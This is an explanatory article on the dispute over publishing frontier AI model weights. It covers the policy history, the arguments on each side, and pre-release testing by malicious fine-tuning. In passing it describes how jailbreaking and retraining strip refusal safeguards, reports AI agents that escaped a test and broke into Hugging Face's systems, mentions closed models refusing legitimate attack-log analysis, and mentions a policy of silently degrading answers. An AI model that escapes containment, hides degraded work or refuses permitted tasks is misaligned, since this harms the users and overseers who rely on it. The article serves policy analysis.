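# Releasing AI Model Weights: Which Factual Questions Drive the Disagreement

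## What releasing model weights means and why it is disputed

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that calculates with them. When a user types a question, the program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The developer sets the weights through an automated process called training, which runs huge amounts of text through the model and, after each batch, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. Training is the expensive part of building a model, and almost everything the model can do depends on the resulting weights.

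A developer can keep a model's weights private or publish them. The weights of a closed model stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Governments, companies and researchers disagree over whether developers should publish the weights of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

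### What a person can do with downloaded weights

First, people who have the weights can run the model privately. How easy this is depends on the model's size. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on a cheap 3-terabyte external drive, but running a model of that size at a useful speed takes a server full of specialised chips. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that other open-weight models are small enough for a personal device. In either case, the requests and answers can stay on machines that the user owns or rents. Users can therefore keep information from outside AI companies, whether it is a hospital's patient records or a criminal's attack plan.

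Someone who downloads the weights can also inspect the model by recording the intermediate numbers at every layer, or by changing a few weights and seeing how the answers change. A customer of a closed model sees mostly its outputs.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's weights to alter its behaviour or skills. The user collects examples of the behaviour they want and adjusts the weights so that the model's answers become more like them. The procedure is the same as in the original training but usually uses far less data. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but they run it on their own servers and can refuse a job.

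Finally, the downloader can pass the weights on, changed or unchanged, and people often do. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, showing that Alibaba's models had more user-made variants there in March 2026 than Google's and Meta's combined. Developers attach licences that set terms for all these uses, but the limits are legal and nothing in the file enforces them.

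### Open weights are not open source

Journalists and officials often call these models "open source", a term from ordinary software, where source code is text that a programmer can read, check and rebuild into a working program. A programmer cannot read weights in that way or learn from them how the developer produced them. To reproduce a model from scratch, an outsider would also need the training code and the training data. A model is fully open source only if its developer discloses the data, the code and the weights, while the developer of a closed model usually keeps all three private. Many releases fall in between. Xinhua reported that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, but did not list the training data among the published materials.

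The choice of word also matters for safety. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* deliberately uses "open-weight" on the grounds that openness generally makes ordinary software more secure, because many people review the code, whereas open weights also let users remove the protections.

### Which safeguards a developer gives up

There are two kinds of safeguards against misuse. System-level safeguards surround the model, and only its host can enforce them. The host can scan requests for signs of misuse, such as malware writing, and block them before they reach the model. It can also scan the model's answers and close the accounts of people who keep trying. Weight-level safeguards are trained into the model. A developer can fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it is likely to refuse such requests, or remove texts on a dangerous subject from the training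 data so that the model never learns it.

| Safeguard | Kind | Closed model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | System-level | The host applies them to every conversation | They work only if whoever runs the copy installs them |
| Monitoring and account bans | System-level | The host sees the usage and can cut a user off | The developer sees nothing and has no account to close |
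| Training to refuse harmful requests | Weight-level | Users can try to word their way around it, but only the host can change the weights | It comes with the file, and further training can weaken it |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Weight-level | Only the host can add it to the weights | The gap comes with the file, and a downloader can try to fill it |

After release, the developer loses all safeguards of the first kind on copies that run elsewhere. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, wrote that the developer of an open model cannot watch for dangerous uses as a closed provider can, "at least, in theory". The developer keeps these safeguards on its own service. Moonshot, for example, also sells access to Kimi K3 through an API, where it can apply filters and ban users like any other host. A bank that runs its own copy may well add filters too, but someone who downloaded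 the model to misuse it will not.

The second kind of safeguard survives the download, but anyone who has the weights can change them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, names fine-tuning and jailbreaking as two ways around it. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse, and it works on closed models too. Releasing the weights also lets people alter the model itself, with unlimited attempts and no host monitoring them. Tamper resistance is how well a weight-level safeguard holds up against deliberate modification.

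### Why a release cannot be recalled

The developer of a closed model can cut off access to it, as Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

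A developer cannot recall published weights. It can take the file off its own page, but copies on other people's drives will still work without any connection to the developer. A corrected version does not overwrite the old one, so if a tester finds a dangerous ability six months after release, anyone with a copy of the original can keep using it. Companies that defend open weights accept this. In an open letter of July 2026, Microsoft (2026) and its co-signatories wrote that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse".

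Some writers think the point is overstated. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban could reach all of these. This is a fair argument about the largest models, which few people can run on hardware of their own. It is much weaker for a model that fits on a laptop, and for any model it would slow new users down without touching copies already made. A developer who holds a model back can still publish it next year. One who publishes it has made the decision for good, and much of the heat in the dispute comes from this asymmetry. (Thieves can copy a closed model's weights as well, and a stolen copy is just as hard to get back.)

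### From the NTIA report to Kimi K3

On 30 July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, published a report on releasing model weights. Its fact sheet, NTIA (2024), summarized the recommendation as monitoring without mandatory restrictions. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered three options: restrict the availability of weights, keep evaluating the models and build the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness. The agency chose the second and left open the option of restricting weights later, because it lacked evidence on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

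A US export rule on model weights likewise exempted weights that a developer had already published. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau explained that the economic and social benefits of open weights currently outweighed their risks.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to work through problems in steps. Its quality surprised the industry. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have speculated ever since that Beijing would eventually force its companies to close their models, but that the open releases have continued. According to figures Xinhua cites, Chinese models made up 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to summer 2026.

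Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in overall intelligence, behind two closed American models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 20 July the news site Axios reported that the Trump administration was looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays that report, lists procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings among the ideas. It also says that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would block American access to their technology without a government licence.

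The industry responded on 24 July with the open letter led by Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. It urged policymakers to promote open-weight models, mainly to support American competitiveness. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted that the letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*. OpenAI and Google signed late. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban but wanted mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Moonshot put the full weights of Kimi K3 online the same day, so much of the argument took place before anyone outside the company could download the model.

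### What governments have done since

The United States had not banned open-weight models by autumn 2026. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, published on 15 October, Zhou (2026) found that no Chinese open-weight developer had been added to the Entity List over distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Zhou describes a narrower American response that includes procurement bans, which limit who may buy or use a model but do not restrict its publication. On 4 November, in *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

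China has gone further, though well short of a prohibition. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. MOFCOM (2026), in Announcement No. 48, invited comments until 15 November. Effective immediately and until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any listed technology, including by licensing it for use abroad. According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, an account linked to the state broadcaster gave the thresholds for large models as more than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten.

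Kimi K3 is over the second threshold, but the draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not apply to that release. A successor of the same size would count as restricted, though the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases. The same account says that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have already registered and obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the proposal does not cover customers abroad who use a Chinese model through an API. For now, the Chinese rules mostly require companies to report a release, but they also give Beijing a procedure it could later use to refuse one.

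### Cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion about a dispute. Suppose a couple disagree about how to get to a wedding. She wants to drive because she thinks the bridge on the way has reopened, and he wants to take the train because he thinks it is still closed. If each would switch on learning they were wrong, whether the bridge is open is their crux, and they can settle the argument by calling to check. They may also disagree about how comfortable the train is, but if neither would change plans over that, resolving it would not help them decide.

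Both sides of the public argument about open weights grant that releases carry some risk, and the signatories of the July letter called the risks "real and distinct". *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by a supporter of open weights, argues that the real disagreement is over when the risks justify restricting a release, and whether restrictions would make anyone safer or mainly concentrate power in the largest laboratories. These questions are partly factual, and NTIA's position in 2024 depended on a factual question of this kind. The agency declined to recommend restrictions because it lacked evidence on marginal risk, but said the government could restrict future models if it came to judge that the risks sufficiently outweighed the benefits. Measurements of what the models can do will not change the mind of someone who would oppose or support restrictions whatever the evidence showed.

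## The case for releasing weights

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter to policymakers, contains most of the arguments that companies make for open weights. Twenty-five companies signed at first, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* noted that Google and OpenAI, which signed later, offer mostly closed models. The signatories ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" but do not commit to releasing anything, so both companies could sign without changing their own practice. Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome, since every additional model creates demand for the chips and other hardware that companies such as Nvidia sell.

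### Access, competition and control

The signatories begin with the example of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. They want AI to develop the same way, as a shared base that others build on.

The signatories' argument from access is mainly about cost. A start-up or a university can begin with a finished model instead of paying to train one. It can use a small, cheap model for a routine job such as sorting invoices, and pay frontier prices only for problems that need a frontier model. The signatories think AI will be affordable for billions of everyday tasks only if organisations can choose in this way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, adds that open weights can also serve people whom large developers may neglect,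 such as speakers of less common languages and users without reliable internet.

One argument for releasing weights is that it increases competition among companies selling AI. The developer of a closed model decides who may offer it and on what terms. When the weights are public, any hosting company can offer the model, and customers who dislike one host's prices can switch to another without changing models. The signatories also expect competition in chips, cloud services and applications. One signatory, the venture capital firm a16z, argues that free tools also make it easier to found a company by lowering research costs.

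The market for AI models is concentrated, as supporters of releasing weights complain. Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models capture about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, although open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. Brookings attributes this to lock-in, where developers build on one provider's system and find it hard to leave. However, the figures also suggest that publishing good weights has not been enough to end the concentration.

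The argument from control is also about lock-in. A bank that builds its customer service on a closed model depends on the provider's prices and rules, and on how long the provider keeps that model running. If the bank holds the weights, it can keep its data on its own machines, run the model where it likes and keep any improvements it makes. Governments reason similarly. In a Tony Blair Institute report, a contributor speaking for Ukraine says the country chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national language model because sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". The argument applies even to models some way behind the frontier, as long as they are good enough for the job.

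### Defence and scrutiny

The signatories concede the risks but oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. Closed models are not always available for this work. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of an attack on its own systems in July 2026, commercial closed models refused, so it used open models that it could run itself.

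The signatories also dispute that closed models are safe by default. Attackers can break into a closed developer's systems, customers can misuse its model, and the model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If many organisations rely on a few such models, one failure affects all of them. Open weights let a large community examine a model's behaviour, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights also help testing, because people who simulate attacks can use the same methods as a real attacker, including changing the weights.

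The comparison with software is weaker here than the letter suggests, because nobody can read weights the way they read code. Researchers mostly have to experiment on them, and may find a dangerous behaviour without finding a clean way to remove it. Outside scrutiny is still worth having. A closed developer can give selected testers deep access to its model, but the developer still decides who tests and on what terms.

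The signatories ask policymakers for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That last phrase puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* states the same rule more exactly, arguing that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that no measure with fewer drawbacks can reduce.

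The letter also defends distillation, which Willison called its one surprising point. The signatories say the technique is widely used, and they want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying instead of broad limits. This matters because American officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American frontier models.

### The academic case: five properties

Two years before the letter, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had made a more guarded case. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other people build applications.) They identify five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones and derive both benefits and risks from them:

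- **Broader access.** Anyone can obtain the weights, because limits on who may have them are hard to enforce. Meta tried to restrict its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and copies soon spread through file-sharing networks.
- **Greater customisability.** Users can fine-tune the model, store its weights less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware, or remove parts it can do without.
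- **Local use.** Users can adapt and run the model on their own machines.
- **No way to rescind access.** Existing copies stay in circulation.
- **Weak monitoring.** The developer does not see the usage, but companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones they run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them.

The benefits come with caveats, which the authors attach themselves:

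| Benefit | How open weights produce it | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| More people decide what a model may do | Users can change behaviour that a closed developer would set for everyone | The original developer still sets the starting point |
| Innovation | Companies can adapt a model to private data, and communities can improve it in their own languages | Open developers usually lack the user feedback that helps closed developers improve their models |
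| Science | Researchers can study the model's internals and repeat an experiment on the same model years later | Some questions, such as where a bias came from, also require the training data |
| Transparency | Auditors and journalists can test the model independently | Weights reveal little about data sources, labour or effects on society, and nobody is obliged to run the tests |
| Less uniformity and market concentration | Customised models fail in more varied ways, and more companies can build products | Training stays expensive, and a few companies still dominate chips and computing |

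Releasing weights helps science more than people may realize. Closed developers regularly retire models, and outsiders can then no longer check published results that depended on them. Closed developers' safeguards can also block legitimate work. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that needed a model without safety filters because it simulated how people behave online, including their toxic speech.

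The same properties also help people who want to misuse a model, and Kapoor and colleagues do not conclude that developers should release every model. They found the research at the time too limited to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse, and called for better studies. Their paper dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a prominent open model. The five properties are the same today, but the balance between benefit and risk depends on what models can do, which has changed a great deal.

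### Why concentrated control is itself a danger

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that releasing them prevents a mass concentration of power and treats the technology as a public good, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. This goes further than the argument from competition, because a market can have low prices and good service while a few companies still decide what everyone else may do with the technology.

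Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, sets out the reasoning at length in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he expects AI to become a basic resource like electricity, the railways or the internet. Whoever controls access to it would then influence who can start a business, do research or accumulate power. A handful of companies now control the most advanced models. Training a new one costs billions of dollars, which the universities where much of the underlying research began cannot afford.

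Market forces may not correct this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that just five companies control the leading foundation models, and it describes a feedback loop in which more data produces better models, which attract more users, who generate more data. A company that gets ahead can therefore stay ahead without doing anything improper.

The next step in the argument is that the public did not elect the heads of these companies and cannot vote them out. Konwinski considers many of them thoughtful, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues in *The Future is for Everyone* that trusting an absolute power to provide for humanity has historically not led to safe outcomes, and he calls a "balance of power" the foundation of safety. Meta has an obvious interest in this view. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has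 worked to destroy Meta's business structure, does not, and it agreed with Zuckerberg on this point the day the essay appeared. The group says it fears a future in which oligarchs control everything.

If the argument is right, restricting advanced AI to a few companies or governments for safety means fewer people can misuse it, but it also creates a danger because nobody outside can check those in control. Konwinski adds that fewer people can find mistakes, and compares AI with medicine and aviation, which became safer because many people could openly challenge assumptions.

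Defenders of open weights argue that access through an app or an API is not enough, because the company keeps the weights and can change the terms of use. Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which the company could silently degrade some responses when a user seemed to be training a competing model. A customer who sees only the answers may never notice such a change. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski is troubled that the company assumed the decision was its own to make.

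Providers can also withdraw a model altogether, and governments can force them to. When Anthropic disabled two Claude models in June 2026, every customer lost them, whereas someone running a downloaded model would have kept it. A 2025 paper by Kapoor et al., quoted in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), calls open weights "likely essential" to reduce exposure to a reversal in corporate strategy. On this view, the user's independence is secure because released weights cannot be recalled, which critics consider the worst feature of a release.

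However, open weights spread only some kinds of power. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that even in open AI, a small group sets the research agenda, decides what to release and when, and chooses the values it trains into the models. People without enough computing power can do little with the weights. Users can keep the models they have, but they cannot make a company release new ones. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), for example, reported in August that Meta would "resume" releasing some open models, starting with Muse Glimmer.

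*Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) likewise distinguishes letting more people use and develop AI from giving more people influence over decisions about it. That influence calls for public hearings, citizens' assemblies or referendums, and the decisions include whether to release a model at all. Konwinski does not think publishing weights is enough either. He rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons in which public and private funders would give independent scientists enough computing power to work at the frontier.

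### What has to be true

Tse and colleagues, one of whose organisations publishes open-weight models itself, write that the benefits of openness do not by themselves determine whether to release a particular frontier model. For such a model, the case for release depends on several factual claims, though not every argument needs all of them:

- The marginal risk of the release is small, or measures less costly than withholding the weights can contain the harm. Supporters do revisit this claim. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, returned to it after a wave of critical software vulnerabilities in October.
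- Defenders gain at least as much from the weights as attackers do, and soon enough to prevent attacks.
- Outside researchers find flaws that the developer missed, and people who run copies install the corrected versions. Tse and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees the second part.
- Enough organisations can afford to run and adapt large models for the weights to spread power beyond a few cloud companies.
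- Contracts, competition law and regulation cannot protect customers of closed models equally well.
- Restrictions in one country would mainly move users to models from elsewhere. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) predicts that American rules penalising open weights would cede leadership in open models to other countries.
- Open-weight models stay close enough to the frontier to limit the power of the closed developers. The difficulty is that a model capable enough to do this may also be capable enough to help with serious attacks.

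## The case for testing first and withholding dangerous models

Most people who argue for withholding the weights of the most capable models want weaker models to stay open. Because nobody can undo a release, they want to know how dangerous a model is before anyone can download it.

They also doubt that society could contain a dangerous model once its weights are released. The February 2026 essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences against AI misuse that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had recently proposed work only while bad actors lack the weights. The one alternative its author has seen is something like worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which no country could set up alone or in time. The author still calls open models an important public good and does not support regulating them today.

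### Amodei's statement

On 27 July 2026, three days after the industry's open letter, Anthropic published a reply by Amodei. He denied that the company wanted a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression. He argues that open weights are irrelevant to this fear, because the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems,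 meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may well add to these risks. But he sees no use in banning American businesses from running Chinese models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he says has never been his goal.

He supports three measures instead:

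- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop the smuggling of chips.
- Governments should act against industrial-scale distillation, which Amodei says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

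Only the testing requirement directly affects whether a developer may publish weights, and it applies to closed models too. The other two measures would slow Chinese developers whether or not they published their weights. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too.

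He agrees with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He considers the opposite at least as likely. On the second claim, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He gives no comparable example for the claim about safeguards.

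Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to answer such questions, but testing can answer them only partly. A test can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on how fast companies can make vaccines or repair software, which no test of a model measures. Amodei also doesn't explain who would run the tests or which results should stop a release, and people who broadly agree with him give different answers.

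### Thresholds, tests and tiers

Some proposals set a level of danger in advance, above which no developer would publish a model's weights. Many developers already have internal rules of this form, called frontier safety policies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes them as nested if-then commitments. If a model reaches a defined level of ability in, say, biological weapons, the company adds certain safeguards, and above a higher level it may not release the model publicly at all. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in this way because of the model's hacking abilities. Zhang warns that nobody knows whether companies would keep such commitments under pressure.

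In their November 2026 framework for Z.AI and Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold for dangerous abilities should be lower for open weights than for a closed model. A closed model's developer can tolerate a somewhat dangerous ability because filters and account bans reduce the risk. For an open release, Tse and colleagues would consider what a well-resourced team could make the model do by modifying its weights, who might use the modified model and where people would run it, then compare the risk with the harm society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable later, for example once the companies that make synthetic DNA check every order for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a formula, and they expect people with different tolerance for risk to reach different conclusions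 about the same model.

Amodei's test-first version requires evidence about each model and leaves open whether openness adds risk, which he says "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". A mandatory test needs a pass mark, so in practice this version also has a threshold. The main difference from today's company policies is that a developer could not skip the test or change the pass mark to suit itself.

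Tiered proposals replace the choice between publishing and withholding with several levels of access. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

| Zone | When a model belongs in it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
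| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and the sites that host the model | Releases in stages, or limits access to vetted researchers, approved users or an API |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular danger, such as biological threats | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates again |

In August 2026, Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 by letting vetted security partners evaluate the model before it published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the delay at about two weeks and contrasts this approach with that of Anthropic and OpenAI, which require organisations to register for as long as they use the models most capable of hacking. A staged release that ends in publication gives defenders a head start, but after that anyone can get the model. Permanent limits keep the model from most attackers, but also from many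 people with harmless uses for it.

In *The Defender’s Window*, published on 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained why a head start for defenders matters. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Brockman took this as a preview of what ordinary attackers would soon be able to do. He wrote that OpenAI had begun earlier in the year to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but that other companies had since published models only a few months behind. He thought the next one, due at the end of August, was likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name it, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* notes that he linked to GLM-5.3.

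Most of Brockman's post is advice to companies on using AI to find and repair their own weaknesses, and he thinks AI may eventually favour defenders. He did not call for a ban or even a delay, but his argument still supports withholding capable models for a time. Many old flaws have yet to be found, and each month without a capable public model gives defenders time to repair some of them before attackers find them.

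Anthropic and OpenAI both sell access to closed models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that cheap open models would be disastrous for such companies' profit margins if they stayed capable enough to turn AI models into a commodity.

### How much proof to demand

Amodei does not presume that open models are dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also favours tiers but is stricter, and would allow an open release of an advanced model only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the signatories of the July letter put it on whoever wants a restriction. The paper acknowledges that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not happened by mid-2025, but does not count this as evidence of safety, because capabilities are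 advancing quickly and the first clear evidence of danger might be a disaster.

A strict requirement to prove that a model is safe may be impossible to meet. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". According to Zhang, who quotes the speech, Krueger did not expect any amount of investment to solve this problem in the foreseeable future. A harmless test result may only mean that the testers did not find the right method to reveal a dangerous ability.

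In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If developers had to rule this out before publishing weights, they might never again publish a frontier model's weights.

A supporter of open weights could object that the standard is one-sided, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public anyway. The usual answer is that Anthropic keeps its system-level safeguards and can withdraw the model. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for an open release, but it does not establish how much more. Özcan and colleagues also do not define "credible evidence" precisely enough to settle a disputed case.

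### What adequate testing would involve

In an ordinary safety test, someone sends the model requests and grades its answers. If the model refuses to help make a nerve agent, the tester learns how the official version behaves but very little about a version that someone has retrained to comply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limits on access and capability, notes that people can turn a model that passed its evaluation into variants that would have failed, and that no mechanism exists to evaluate those variants before people use them.

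Testers therefore need the weights. Tse and colleagues want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal states, so that they can do whatever an attacker could, such as retrain the model, edit its weights directly or merge it with another model. Testing a model only through prompts gives a lower bound on its worst-case capabilities, since a more skilful tester might get more out of it. Deliberately modifying the model gives a better estimate of the most it can do.

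OpenAI ran such a test before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) of OpenAI call the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model could browse the web during this training. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

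The modified model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even an attacker with the company's own training tools would not have brought gpt-oss-120b up to that threshold, and the company went ahead with the release.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It concluded that the release would not, because on most evaluations at least one existing open model came close to the modified gpt-oss without any special training. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the baseline for this kind of comparison changes with each release, since the next developer can compare its own model with the one just released and call the difference small. Tse and colleagues warn that increases in risk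 that look acceptable one release at a time can add up to a large one. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because it does not change when new models are released.

Testers also have to decide which attacker they are imitating. How to interpret a finding that a model gives little help depends on whether the user is a trained virologist or someone who left school at sixteen. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. Skill at modifying models should probably count for less than it seems because, as Tse and colleagues point out, an expert team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for anyone to download. A careful tester would therefore give even a simulated novice the best modified version.

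*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that fine-tuning and other tampering attacks take a lot of computing power, which makes it hard to test the thousands of models already in circulation. Nobody can check every variant that users will make, so the test before release has to estimate the worst of them. Tse and colleagues would also repeat the affected parts of the test whenever the developer materially changes the training data, the training method, the tools the model can use or the way it is released.

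### What developers do now

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that analyzing open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning is necessary for judging the worst case but is rarely done.

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the shortfall. Their review, which the research organisation RAND published in May, covers 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. They judged each family against their own four criteria for "proportional evaluation", which address risks distinct to open weights. Evaluation practices designed mainly for closed models do not account for these risks. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

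The review weakens the assumption that developers already test their open models adequately before release. However, a poor result does not mean that a model is dangerous, and many of the 37 may be harmless. The review's criteria also came out after the models did, so the developers had not broken any agreed standard.

Even a developer that tests thoroughly is judging its own product. OpenAI consulted outside reviewers on gpt-oss, including the evaluation organisation METR. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR believes it at least partly addressed all six that were marked as highly urgent (METR, 2025). Transformer nevertheless describes the release decision as made without external oversight. This is fair in the sense that the reviewers could only advise, while OpenAI chose which advice to take and whether to release the model. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released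 open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Supporters of mandatory testing see this as the main weakness of a voluntary system, because the careful developer bears the cost of testing and the public still gets an untested model.

### Factual claims behind the case

A strict threshold requires more of the following claims than a short delay does, but the case as a whole depends on most of them:

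- Some open-weight models give attackers substantial help that they could not get from existing models or other tools, or will do so soon.
- In at least one field, attackers can use this help faster than defenders can respond.
- Attackers can remove the safeguards in the weights at a cost they can afford. If those safeguards held, a developer could publish a capable model without making its dangerous abilities available.
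- Tests can pick out the dangerous models before release without also stopping many harmless ones.
- Closed developers can protect their weights from thieves and prevent most misuse of their own services. Otherwise withholding the weights achieves little.
- Limited access gives researchers and defenders most of what they would get from a download. Tiered release depends heavily on this.
- Other developers do not soon publish an equally capable model. Zhang notes that competition between companies and countries discourages any single developer from holding back, so this probably requires rules that also bind developers in China.

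## The factual questions on which the two cases differ

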